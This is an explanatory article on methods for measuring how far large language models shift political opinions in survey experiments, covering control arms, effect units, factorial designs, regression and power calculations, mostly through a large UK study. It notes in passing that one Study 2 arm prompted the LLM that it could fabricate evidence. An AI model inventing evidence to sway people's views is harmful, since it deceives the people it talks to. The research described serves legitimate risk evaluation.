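# Measuring the persuasiveness of large language models in survey experiments: design, comparison groups and effect sizes

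## What a persuasion experiment compares

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes replies to whatever a user types; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In a persuasion experiment, survey participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often a political one, then exchange messages with an LLM instructed to change their minds, and then rate the same statement again. The LLM is the persuader and the participant is the persuadee. Researchers compare the persuadees' answers with those of other participants in the same survey who have no such conversation.

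Researchers usually publish the result of a persuasion experiment as a single figure, such as "10 points". Its meaning depends on who was in the two groups, what the comparison group did instead, and what kind of point the researchers counted.

### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

Suppose that a participant answers 50 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement) before the conversation, and 62 after it. Some or all of that 12-point change might have happened without the conversation. People rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, and a person who has just had to think about an issue may reconsider it on their own. Measuring the conversation's effect on this participant would require knowing the answer they would have given at the same moment without it, which nobody can observe.

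Statisticians write the two possible answers as Y(1), with the conversation, and Y(0), without it. The effect on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), and for every person one of the two terms is missing. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over everyone in the experiment:

average treatment effect = mean of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

The second form is the useful one because it contains two separate averages. Researchers can estimate each average from a different group of people, provided the two groups are alike.

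The survey software randomly assigns each participant to one of several groups, called arms. People in the treatment arm talk with the persuader, and people in the control arm do not. Because assignment does not depend on age, party, initial opinion or stubbornness, the arms are similar on average in these traits and in those nobody thought to measure. If participants could choose whether to argue with a chatbot, curious and open-minded people might be more likely to do so, and a difference in final opinions could reflect that choice rather than the effect of the conversation.

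If the treatment arm's average moves from 50 to 62 and the control arm's from 50 to 52, the estimated effect is 62 − 52 = 10 points. The treatment arm's 12-point change overstates the effect by 2 points, because the control arm moved that much without any persuasion. Subtracting one change from the other (12 − 2) also gives 10, because both arms started at 50. In real data the starting averages differ a little by chance, so the two calculations disagree slightly, and researchers normally use a statistical model that takes each person's first answer into account. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a UK study with 76,977 participants, defines the persuasive effect as the difference in mean final opinion between the treatment group and a control group.

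Researchers need a control arm even if opinions seem to hold steady on their own. Opinions looked very stable in the control arm of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, where first and second answers correlated at .94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). But a correlation does not detect a shift that everybody shares. If every person in the control arm drifted up by exactly 2 points, the correlation would be 1, and only the arm's average would show the drift.

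An average treatment effect of 10 points can arise because everyone moved by 10, or because one person in five moved by 50 and the rest stayed put, so it doesn't show how far a typical person moved. Random assignment also balances the arms only on average, so a small experiment can end up with lopsided groups. If answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 30 points, the averages of two arms of 50 people each will commonly differ by about 6 points by chance. With 1,000 people in each arm, the figure falls to about 1.3. Experiments have become so large partly because a difference of 1 or 2 points between two persuaders would otherwise be hard to distinguish from chance.

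The effect is also measured relative to what the control group did. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, gave control participants a neutral text on, for example, the history of skiing. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed theirs a video unrelated to politics. Other researchers only ask control participants for their opinion again, or have them chat about a neutral topic. Each choice removes different influences from the estimate.

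### Scale points and percentage points

The 10 in the example is a distance along the answer scale, and its unit is most clearly called a scale point. A percentage point is a unit of difference between two shares. If 40% of one group and 45% of another sign a petition, the difference is 5 percentage points. Papers in this field use "percentage points", or "pp", for both. Hackenburg and colleagues use "pp" for movement on a 0–100 scale, while Bai and colleagues write plain "points". *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an estimate that one AI-written message shifted policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points, which a newcomer could easily misread as six people in every hundred changing sides.

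Conversely, a difference in percentage points can be mislabelled as scale points. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on a five-step scale, then recoded each answer as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference. The average of these values is the share of supporters, so the effect is a difference between two shares. For one issue they report it as "0.203 scale points", which is 20.3 percentage points. A reader who compared it with a 10-point effect on a 0–100 scale would be comparing different things.

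No formula converts one unit into the other. Take 100 people and count as a supporter anyone who answers above 50:

| Before | After | Shift in the average (scale points) | Change in the share of supporters (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 30 | All at 40 | 10 | 0 |
| All at 45 | All at 55 | 10 | 100 |
| All at 30 | 80 stay at 30, 20 move to 80 | 10 | 20 |

The average change in attitude does not show how many people switched sides, because that depends on where they started and who moved. Studies also measure persuasion in different ways. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven studies that met their criteria for comparing LLMs with human persuaders. The outcomes included answers on five-step and 101-step scales and the share of people who complied with advice, so the researchers had to convert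 every result into standard deviations before combining them.

### Crowd-workers, prompts and preregistration

Most participants are crowd-workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through online platforms such as Prolific. Random assignment makes the arms of an experiment comparable, but it doesn't make the participants representative of the wider public. That would require random sampling, in which researchers draw participants by lot from the whole population. An experiment can therefore give a sound estimate of an effect among crowd-workers without showing how large the effect would be among other people. In the last of their three experiments, Bai and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US population on a range of demographic measures. This makes the sample more representative, but people who answer surveys for money may still differ from the public in ways those measures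 don't capture.

Researchers assign the LLM its side of the argument in a prompt, a written instruction given before the conversation starts. The simplest prompt contains the statement, the position to defend, and a line such as "Be as persuasive as you can". More elaborate prompts also specify a method, such as telling stories or citing facts. Researchers can also randomise which prompt the LLM receives and then compare two treatment arms directly.

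The side that the prompt assigns to the LLM affects what the experiment estimates. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the LLMs defend one fixed position on each issue, regardless of what the participant already thought. In the second, the LLM argued against the view the participant had just expressed. Only the first design includes people who already agree with the LLM, and someone who already answers 95 cannot move up another 10 points. For this reason alone, two experiments with the same model and issue could produce different averages.

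To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated plan for what they will measure, which arms they will compare and how they will calculate the effect, before they look at the results. Without a plan, a team could try many outcomes and subgroups and publish whichever came out well. If a treatment has no effect and a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

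Researchers who preregister a plan can still run other analyses, but the plan lets readers distinguish the tests they announced from the patterns they noticed afterwards. Bai and colleagues label as exploratory their finding that messages moved Democrats more than Republicans. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, preregistered their test of whether larger models persuade better. They explained the pattern by suggesting that larger models more reliably write coherent text and stay on topic, but this explanation came from an analysis they had not preregistered, so it deserves somewhat less confidence. Preregistration also does not make a choice a good one. Chen and colleagues followed their plan when they recoded answers into support and non-support, so they did not pick the recoding to flatter the results, but it still discards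 the difference between mild and strong support.

### From single messages to live conversations

In the first experiments of this kind, around 2022 and 2023, researchers gave participants a static message, a fixed persuasive text that the reader cannot answer. Some early studies only asked people how persuasive a text seemed, which is a weaker test because a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion. Bai and colleagues measured opinions before and after the message in three experiments that they ran in November and December 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models. By the spring of 2024, experiments had become much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues used 24 models to generate 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words and tested them on 25,982 people in the United States, with one group reading human-written messages and another reading nothing.

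Experiments with live exchanges began while this work was still going on. In March 2024, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) presented a randomised trial in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some arms, the opponent had personal information about the participant. By the end of that year, the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treated static messages and multi-turn exchanges with people as separate branches of research. (A turn is one message from the persuadee and the persuader's reply.) Most large experiments since then, including the UK study, have used conversations.

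Moving from static messages to conversations changed the treatment. Everyone who reads a static message reads the same words, and the researchers can check those words beforehand. In a conversation, the participant's replies shape the treatment. Someone who raises the cost of a policy will hear about costs, while the next person in the same arm may hear about fairness. The researchers hold the model, the prompt and the rules of the chat constant. The average treatment effect of a conversation arm is therefore the effect of assigning people to that procedure, averaged over the exchanges it produces.

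Comparing the older message studies with the newer conversation studies is a risky way to measure what conversation adds, because the conversation studies also tended to use newer models. Of the 12 comparisons in the studies that Hölbling and colleagues collected, seven used single messages and five used conversations. All five conversations were with GPT-4 or a Claude model, while five of the seven message comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to one format or the other can separate the effect of format from that of model generation.

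### Why governments and laboratories want the numbers

Developers can test many abilities of an LLM by giving it questions with known answers. But as Hackenburg and colleagues argued in 2024, measuring persuasion reliably requires real people whose attitudes may or may not change, which makes persuasion experiments slower and more expensive than automated tests.

Public bodies have funded persuasion experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, co-ran the large UK study to understand what makes conversational AI effective at shifting political attitudes, according to its *How do AI models persuade?* The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funded the study, according to Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. In the European Union, the Code of Practice for developers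 of the most capable general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks, and its text, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, singles out multi-turn interactions. Developers who sign the Code commit to evaluations that are accurate within the test setting and informative about conditions outside it. Random assignment helps much more with the first requirement than with the second.

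AI laboratories disagree about whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a "harmful manipulation" threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google calls the threshold exploratory and does not specify how many scale points of change would meet it, so an experimental result alone cannot show that a model has crossed it. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the nine studies, with more than 10,000 participants, that underlie Google DeepMind's tests, and cautions that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity and weapons. It removed persuasion from the framework in *Our updated Preparedness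 Framework* (2025), leaving it to rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

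## How a conversation experiment is run, from recruitment to debriefing

The UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest of these experiments. Its three studies share one procedure, and its supplement contains the full questions, prompts and assignment probabilities. The procedure is easiest to follow through a single participant in Study 1.

### One participant's path

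Participants are adults in the UK who are fluent in English and find the study on Prolific. They read a consent form saying that the study may involve a conversation with an AI model. They also take a short writing test, in which they describe one thing they would change about the world and why. GPT-4 marks each answer as coherent or incoherent, and only people with coherent answers can take part. The test is lenient enough that wishing everyone were poorer passes, though "i love dogs and cats" fails because it doesn't answer the question. The test comes before random assignment, so it cannot make the arms differ, but it limits the sample to people willing and able to write a few sentences.

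The participant then reports their age, gender, education, party, political views and trust in AI, and answers two factual questions about the UK Parliament. Another question appears to be about news habits but contains an instruction to ignore the question and pick a particular answer, which shows whether the participant is reading.

Next, the software picks one of ten political issues at random. Suppose it picks the statement that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant answers three questions about it on 0–100 scales: whether they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They also explain their view in writing.

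The software assigns the participant to an arm only at this point. In Study 1, participants had a 75% chance of being assigned a persuasive conversation, a 5% chance of a static persuasive message, and a 20% chance of the control group. Most of the control group chatted with an LLM about a harmless topic such as dogs or office work.

Our participant gets a persuasive conversation. The researchers prompt the LLM to greet the participant and start persuading them to support the statement, without revealing this goal. If the participant already agrees, the LLM should try to strengthen their agreement. It therefore argues for the same side whatever the participant thinks, as in Chen and colleagues' first experiment.

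After the chat, participants answer the same three questions again. The software then shows them their earlier and later scores and asks them to explain any difference. In Studies 1 and 3, participants also report whether the messages were in correct English, whether they were about the assigned issue, and which side they supported, so the researchers can check that the LLM followed its instructions. Finally, participants rate how enjoyable the chat was, how much they learned, how strong the arguments were and how well the LLM understood them. These ratings come after the opinion questions, so they cannot influence those answers.

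The debriefing discloses that an AI wrote the messages and that the study tested whether LLMs can change political views. It encourages participants to reflect on any change in their views and explains how to withdraw their data. It also warns in general terms that LLMs can be inaccurate. In Study 2, the prompt for one group, in which 1,840 people completed the study, told the LLM that it was free to fabricate evidence. The debriefing does not mention this instruction or correct any particular claim.

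### How long people chatted

Participants had to complete at least 2 turns and could have at most 10. They received a fixed fee, so nobody earned more by staying longer. Hackenburg and colleagues report that persuasive conversations still lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average, and conclude that participants found them engaging. That is plausible, but conscientious crowd-workers might also have continued because they thought the task called for it.

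The average number of turns depends on whose messages are counted. The LLM opens each chat, so it normally sends one more message than the participant. Based on the message counts in the supplement, the LLM sent about 7.3 messages per persuasive conversation and the participant about 6.1. Participants wrote an average of 6.9 messages in the first conversation of Study 1, but only about 5 in Study 2 and just under 6 in Study 3.

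Other researchers fix the length. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions, every chat ended after three messages from each side. A fixed length gives everyone a similar amount of persuasion. A flexible length is closer to a conversation that people can leave when they like, but it lets the treatment affect the length. In Study 1, when neither LLM had personal information about the participant, one that began by drawing out the participant's views received 7.9 messages per chat, while one that argued like a professional debater received 6.4. A comparison of the two approaches therefore includes that difference in length.

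When conversation length is flexible, researchers also can't measure its effect by comparing people who talked for longer with people who stopped sooner. People who stayed for 10 turns might change their minds more than people who left after 2 because those who find an argument convincing may be more inclined to keep talking. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to assign it at random.

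### The software behind a live chat

In a live chat experiment, the software has to assemble the prompt while the participant waits. It combines the base instruction, the assigned issue, a description of the persuasion strategy and sometimes the participant's earlier answers. A survey with static messages doesn't need this step because it can store every text in advance.

The software then sends the prompt to a model. Researchers reach proprietary models such as GPT-4o through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For open models, which anyone can download, they have to arrange their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues credit two team members with hosting models, and they used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. An LLM works only from the text it receives, so the software normally resends the whole conversation whenever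 the participant writes something. The software also has to count the turns, let the participant leave after the second, close the chat after the tenth, and store each message with the participant's survey answers.

Some arms in Studies 2 and 3 used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. Each time the participant wrote, the persuader produced 12 candidate replies (20 in Study 3), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

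A live model, unlike a printed message, may take a minute to answer or never answer, and the participant may give up. If this happens more often with one model than with another, the people who remain in the two arms may no longer be comparable. Researchers need a time-out rule that sets how long the software waits and whether it tries again. They should also decide in advance how to handle participants whose chat broke down. Hackenburg and colleagues do not name their survey software or describe a time-out rule.

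The message counts in one arm of Study 2 suggest that something occasionally went wrong. The LLM sent an average of 5.7 messages per chat, with a standard deviation of 10.6. The standard deviation could not be that large if every chat stopped at 10 turns, so a few records must contain far more messages than the rules allowed. The participants' messages in that arm look normal, with an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Perhaps the software requested or saved some replies repeatedly. The arm contained only 1,595 of the 27,605 people in Study 2, so the fault is unlikely to matter for the main results, but researchers should publish message counts so that readers can detect such faults.

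### Several experiments in one

For a participant who is due to have a persuasive conversation, the software makes several more random choices. It picks the model. It decides whether the conversation is personalised, which in Study 1 meant giving the LLM the participant's first score and written reasons. (In Studies 2 and 3, personal information also included age, party and other background details.) And it picks one of eight prompts:

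- *Information* tells the LLM to concentrate on facts and evidence.
- *Deep canvassing* tells it to draw out the participant's views before arguing.
- *Storytelling* relies on personal narratives.
- *Norms* emphasises that other people agree.
- *Moral reframing* connects the issue to the participant's values.
- *Debate* combines rhetorical devices from parliamentary speeches.
- *Mega* describes all of the above and lets the LLM choose.
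- *None* only tells it to be as persuasive as possible.

A factorial design randomises several features independently, so every participant contributes to every comparison. In Study 1, 22,149 people completed a persuasive conversation. To estimate the effect of personalisation, the researchers can compare the 11,122 people whose conversation was personalised with the 11,027 whose conversation was not. Both groups contain nearly the same mix of models and prompts, because the software chose those separately. The researchers can also divide the same participants by prompt, with about 2,800 in each group, or by model. Separate experiments on models, prompts and personalisation would need about three times as many people for the same precision.

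The design is much weaker for questions about one exact combination of conditions. A participant had a 1.4% chance (0.75 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.125) of having a personalised storytelling conversation with GPT-4o. That is about 420 out of 30,000 people, and only about 42 of them would have discussed carbon emissions.

Each feature's estimated effect is also an average over the other features. GPT-4o was used in 30% of the persuasive conversations in Study 1, so the estimated effect of personalisation depends heavily on its effect with GPT-4o. The team deliberately split participants unequally, sorting the models into size groups and giving the smallest ones only 10% of participants between them. This left 6,686 people who completed a conversation with GPT-4o and 663 with the smallest model, so the estimate for GPT-4o is about two and a half times as precise as the one for the smallest model.

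For Study 2, the team selected conversations from Study 1 in which opinions had moved more than a statistical model predicted. They then trained two of Meta's open Llama models to imitate those conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Combining this with the reward model gave four versions of each Llama model: one with neither method, two with one method each, and one with both. This kind of training is called post-training because it comes after a model has learned from its main body of text.

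| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 December 2024 to 12 January 2025 | 7 March to 10 April 2025 | 17 April to 9 May 2025 |
| Participants with a final answer | 29,560 | 27,605 | 19,812 |
| Persuaders | 13 models, from a very small Qwen model to GPT-4o | 2 Llama models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 2 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 |
| Main question | Do larger models persuade better? | Does post-training for persuasion help? | How do the newest models compare? |
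| Chance of assignment to control | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Static persuasive message | Yes | No | Yes |

The factorial design of Study 2 is incomplete because the Llama models without fine-tuning were randomly assigned one of the eight prompts, but the fine-tuned versions were not. The two groups therefore differ in their instructions as well as their training, which makes the estimated effect of fine-tuning harder to interpret than that of the reward model.

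The small control groups in Studies 2 and 3 also make it more likely that chance will shift all the estimated effects in the same direction. In Study 3, every effect relative to control depends on the same 1,052 people. If their final answers happened to average a point too low, every model's effect would look a point too high. Direct comparisons between two models avoid this problem because they don't use the control group.

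### Where the 707 issues came from

The ten statements in the first conversation of Study 1 came from surveys by YouGov, a polling company. Hackenburg and colleagues chose them to cover different policy areas and to balance left and right. Four lean towards Labour, four lean towards the Conservatives and two are neutral. The researchers also wanted statements with moderate public support, so that most participants had room to change their views.

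For the rest of the project, the team built a much longer list from two sources. They collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and used GPT-4o to remove those that concerned named individuals, were irrelevant to current UK politics or made sense only in the UK, which left 384. They also chose 15 policy areas. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative statements for each, which gave another 360. The team then checked all 744 by hand and kept 697, which brought the total to 707 with the original ten.

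Hackenburg and colleagues classified 49.4% of their 697 statements as closer to Labour, 31.1% as closer to the Conservatives and the rest as neutral, though they call the set politically balanced. The imbalance matters little when they compare two models, since both argue for statements from the same list. It could affect the overall average effect if LLMs argue better for one side or if participants are more receptive to that side.

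A long list makes the average less dependent on the choice of issue. Suppose that the true effect of a conversation varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 5 scale points. An experiment on a single randomly chosen issue could easily miss the average across issues by 5 points, however many people took part. With J issues, the typical error from the choice of issues is 5/√J:

- 1 issue: 5 points
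- 10 issues: 1.6 points
- 697 issues: 0.2 points

Using many issues means the researchers learn very little about any one of them. Study 1 had about 3,000 participants per statement in its first conversation, while Study 3 had about 28. The formula also assumes that the issues are a random sample. In practice they represent whatever a pollster asks about and GPT-4o treats as a typical policy dispute, so the average may not carry over to opinions about a particular candidate, for example.

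Using several prompts helps for the same reason. LLMs can respond differently to small changes in wording, so an experiment with a single prompt might mostly measure how good that prompt was. Averaging over eight prompts makes the overall result less dependent on any one of them, but it helps less with claims about a single strategy, because the team wrote only one prompt for each. If storytelling does badly, the cause may be the strategy itself or the way its prompt was written.

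### How many people took part

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 participants in the abstract of its journal version, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000. The total is the sum of the three studies' samples, so anyone who joined more than one study is counted more than once. The methods section of the accepted paper reports 42,357 different Prolific accounts, a figure that was not in the preprint.

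On average, then, each person took part in 1.8 of the three studies. If nobody took the same study twice, at least 17,310 people (about 41%) took part in more than one.

The total of 76,977 also leaves out some conversations. Participants in Study 1 could have a second conversation, with GPT-4o and on an issue from the longer list, and 28,549 people completed this part, including its control group. These second conversations are why the researchers could analyse more than 91,000 persuasive conversations even though some participants were in control groups.

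Repeated participation does not undermine the comparison within a study, because each study assigned people afresh and so spread repeat participants across its arms by chance. But the headline total includes some people more than once, so the results come from a narrower group. Studying the same person three times does not reveal whether regular Prolific users are unusually easy or hard to persuade. Weighting the results to match the UK census on age, sex and education left the main findings about model size essentially unchanged, but it could not adjust for how often people take surveys, which the census does not record.

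Returning participants may also have guessed in Study 2 that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, because the debriefing they read after Study 1 explained that study's purpose. They were in every arm, including the control group, but only those in the persuasive arms faced an attempt at persuasion that they could resist or go along with. Their knowledge could therefore have made the measured effect smaller or larger. Comparing newcomers with returning participants within Studies 2 and 3 would give some indication of the direction, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

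## Measuring opinion before and after the conversation

In the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant gave numerical answers to three questions before the chat and again after it. To calculate an effect from these answers, researchers have to combine the three questions, decide which direction counts as persuasion, and choose what to do with the answers from before the chat.

### Combining three answers into one score

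One of the three questions is whether the policy would be a bad idea. A high answer to it means opposition, so researchers subtract that answer from 100 before averaging the three. A participant who answers 60 for support, 30 for bad idea and 65 for good consequences has a score of (60 + 70 + 65)/3 = 65.

Averaging the three answers reduces noise. A person's exact slider position is partly random, and if the random errors on the three questions are unrelated, averaging shrinks their typical size by about 42% (a factor of √3). Averaging also raises the correlation between two measurements of an opinion that has not changed. If any two of the questions correlate at 0.7, a single question asked twice would correlate with itself at about 0.7, and the three-question average at about 0.88. Averaging does not remove errors that affect all three answers, such as misreading the policy.

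The reversed question also reduces the error from people who agree with everything. Someone who drags all three sliders to 80 without reading scores 60 instead of 80. A steady habit of agreeing would matter little for the estimated effect anyway, because it is equally common in both arms.

*The AI's Poker Face* measured opinion with a single question, which asked whether feminism has "not gone far enough" (0) or has "gone too far" (10). The researchers feared that answering several questions on the topic beforehand would anchor people to their first position, and added questions on social media and climate change as distractors. In the control arm, people's first and second answers correlated at .94, which suggests that relying on one question added little noise. But a single number from 0 to 10 is easy to remember, so some of that stability may come from people recalling their first answer.

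The meaning of a change in score depends on which side the LLM argued. In the UK study the LLM always argues for the statement, so a higher final score means that the participant moved towards the LLM's position. Some statements lean left and others right, so an average effect of 10 points doesn't mean that participants as a group moved left or right. *The AI's Poker Face* had one arm for each side of the argument. Pooling the arms without reversing the scores in one would make equal and opposite shifts cancel out.

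Reversing scores needs more care when the LLM argues against each participant's initial answer, as in Chen and colleagues' second experiment. For a 0–100 outcome, researchers would have to reverse the scores of everyone who starts above 50. However, some people who answer 80 would normally answer 70, and they tend to give a lower answer the second time even if nobody argues with them. After the reversal, this regression to the mean looks like movement towards the LLM's position. It also happens in the control arm, so comparing the two arms removes it, but only if researchers reverse the control scores by the same rule.

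### Ceilings and floors

On a scale that ends at 100, a participant who starts at 92 can rise by at most 8 points. If one persuader would have moved this person by 6 points and a better one by 10, the measured changes are 6 and 8, so the gap between the persuaders shrinks from 4 points to 2. This ceiling therefore reduces measured differences between persuaders as well as the average measured effect.

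*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in a set of experiments. The LLMs' advantage over the human persuaders was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting attitude and 3.7 points at the 75th. The researchers suggest that people who already agreed had less room to move. These people may also have been familiar with the arguments, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

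In the 2025 study, the average persuasive conversation moved participants by 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. The overall average therefore depends on the mix of starting opinions in the sample. If 40% of participants disagreed at the start, these figures would imply an effect of about 5.5 points among everyone else. With the same LLM and prompts, a sample in which 60% disagreed would then show an overall effect of about 11.3 points.

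Floor effects can hide backlash. A participant who starts at 0, the bottom of the scale, and finds the chatbot irritating may become more hostile to the policy but will still score 0. Because the scale can record this person moving toward the policy but not away from it, the average effect may look larger than it is. Recruiting more people does not help with this, but choosing statements with moderate initial support does.

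### Three ways to calculate the effect

Suppose that, by chance, the conversation arm starts slightly higher than the control arm, and that it moves from 51 to 62 while the control arm moves from 49 to 50.

The simplest estimate ignores the first answers and compares the final means, which gives 62 − 50 = 12 points. Comparing the changes gives (62 − 51) − (50 − 49) = 10 points. The third option is a regression:

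final score = a + b × arm + c × starting score + error

- *arm* is 1 for a participant in the conversation arm and 0 for one in the control arm.
- *a* is the predicted final score of a control participant who started at 0.
- *b* is the estimated average treatment effect.
- *c* is how much higher the final score tends to be, within an arm, for each extra point at the start.
- *error* is the part of a participant's final score that the other terms do not predict.

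The software chooses a, b and c to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, a method called ordinary least squares. The estimated effect then works out as:

b = difference in final means − c × difference in starting means

If c is 0.8, b is 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.4 points. Setting c to 0 in this formula gives the difference in final means, and setting it to 1 gives the difference in changes. The regression estimates c from the data, and the estimate is usually below 1 because part of any head start is accidental and would have faded by the second measurement.

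With random assignment, all three methods aim at the same average treatment effect (the regression has a slight bias in small samples, which vanishes in large ones). They differ in precision, which researchers express as a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect that results from chance. Let n be the number of people in each arm, s the standard deviation of the scores, and r the correlation between first and final scores within an arm. If s and r are the same in both arms and s does not change between the two measurements, the standard errors are:

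- final means: s × √(2/n)
- changes: s × √(4(1 − r)/n)
- regression: approximately s × √(2(1 − r²)/n)

For s = 30 and n = 1,000, this gives the following standard errors in scale points:

| Correlation r | Final means | Changes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

When the correlation r between the first and final answers is below 0.5, subtracting the first answer adds more noise than it removes, so ignoring it is better than subtracting it. The regression avoids this problem by giving a weakly related first answer little weight. At r = 0.8, the regression reduces the standard error from 1.34 to 0.80, which would otherwise require about 2.8 times as many participants.

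Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of regression in the 2025 study, with HC2 standard errors, which do not require the regression's errors to be equally spread in every arm. This is sensible because a conversation that persuades some people and leaves others unmoved will spread out their final scores.

### Why a one-point gap takes thousands of people

Researchers usually want enough participants for 80% power, meaning that if a gap of a given size exists, their test has an 80% chance of detecting it. With the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, the gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Putting the regression's standard error into this condition and solving for n gives:

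n per arm = 2 × 2.8² × s² × (1 − r²) / gap²

With s = 30 and r = 0.8, detecting a 1-point gap between two models takes about 5,100 people per arm. Without the answers given before the conversation, it would take about 14,100. Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula squares the gap. Detecting a 10-point effect takes only about 50 people per arm.

The differences between persuaders are often close to 1 point or smaller. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.51, a gap of 1.25. Giving the LLM personal information about the participant added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. By the formula, detecting an effect of 0.43 points takes about 27,500 people per arm. The team detected it by combining estimates from all their persuasive conversations, more than 91,000 of them.

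This result also roughly checks the assumed values of s and r. If about half of those conversations were personalised, the formula gives a standard error of 0.12 points, close to the 0.11 implied by the width of the published interval.

### When the same people appear more than once

The formulas so far treat every conversation as independent. This is a reasonable approximation for the 2025 study, because the researchers analysed each round of chats separately and most people appeared once in each round. It is less reasonable for the first three of the 2026 experiments, in which 4,055 persuadees had 16,088 conversations, about four each, and 19 professional canvassers held 975 of those conversations, about 51 each.

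Two conversations with the same canvasser are likely to have more similar results than two conversations with different ones. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used a mixed model in these experiments. Written as an equation, it is:

final score = a + c × starting score + issue + group + d × attempt + persuader + persuadee + error

- *issue* is a separate adjustment for each of the ten policy statements.
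- *group* is the effect of a type of persuader, such as LLMs or debaters, relative to the control group. This is the result the researchers want.
- *attempt* is the number of conversations the persuadee has already had, and *d* is the average change in the final score with each of them.
- *persuader* is an adjustment for the individual persuader, who may be better or worse than others in the same group.
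- *persuadee* is an adjustment for the individual participant, whose final scores may tend to be higher or lower than the other terms predict.

The model is "mixed" because it estimates the issue and group terms as separate numbers but assumes that the adjustments for persuaders and persuadees follow a bell curve around zero, whose width it estimates. If the persuader curve is wide, the canvassers' average depends heavily on which 19 canvassers the team recruited, so the model increases the standard error.

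Ignoring this can make a result look much more certain than it is. With s = 30 and r = 0.8, the part of a final score that the starting score doesn't predict has a standard deviation of 18 points. Treating the canvassers' 975 conversations as independent would give their average a standard error of about 0.6 points. But if canvassers differed in skill with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correct standard error would be about 1.3 points. More conversations by the same 19 canvassers would barely reduce it, because most of the uncertainty would come from having so few canvassers.

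The persuaders differed much less than that. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between persuaders in the same group for the laypeople and debaters in the first two experiments. If canvassers vary as little, the correction is negligible, but the researchers could only learn this by fitting a model that allowed for larger differences.

Ignoring repeated persuadees usually does less harm. The software assigned each person to a group again for every conversation, so someone who always ends up with high scores raises the averages of several groups. Including a persuadee term mainly makes the comparison more precise.

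A mixed model also helps avoid mistaking chance for skill. The randomly recruited laypeople held about eight conversations each, so one person's average result has a standard error of more than 6 points, and among 132 such people a few will appear highly persuasive by chance. The model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly for those with fewer conversations. After this adjustment, the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the LLMs.

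The model does not account for carryover, in which one conversation affects the result of the next. For example, a persuadee who has just argued with a forceful LLM may be warier the next time than one who has chatted about a neutral topic. The *attempt* term captures only the average change as people gain experience, so it misses any change that depends on which partner they had before.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study this problem in a simpler setting, where each respondent receives two treatments, A and B, in random order. Averaging over both rounds gives the true effect plus half of the carryover gap, the difference between the average carryover after A and after B. Even large carryover causes no bias if it is equally large in both orders.

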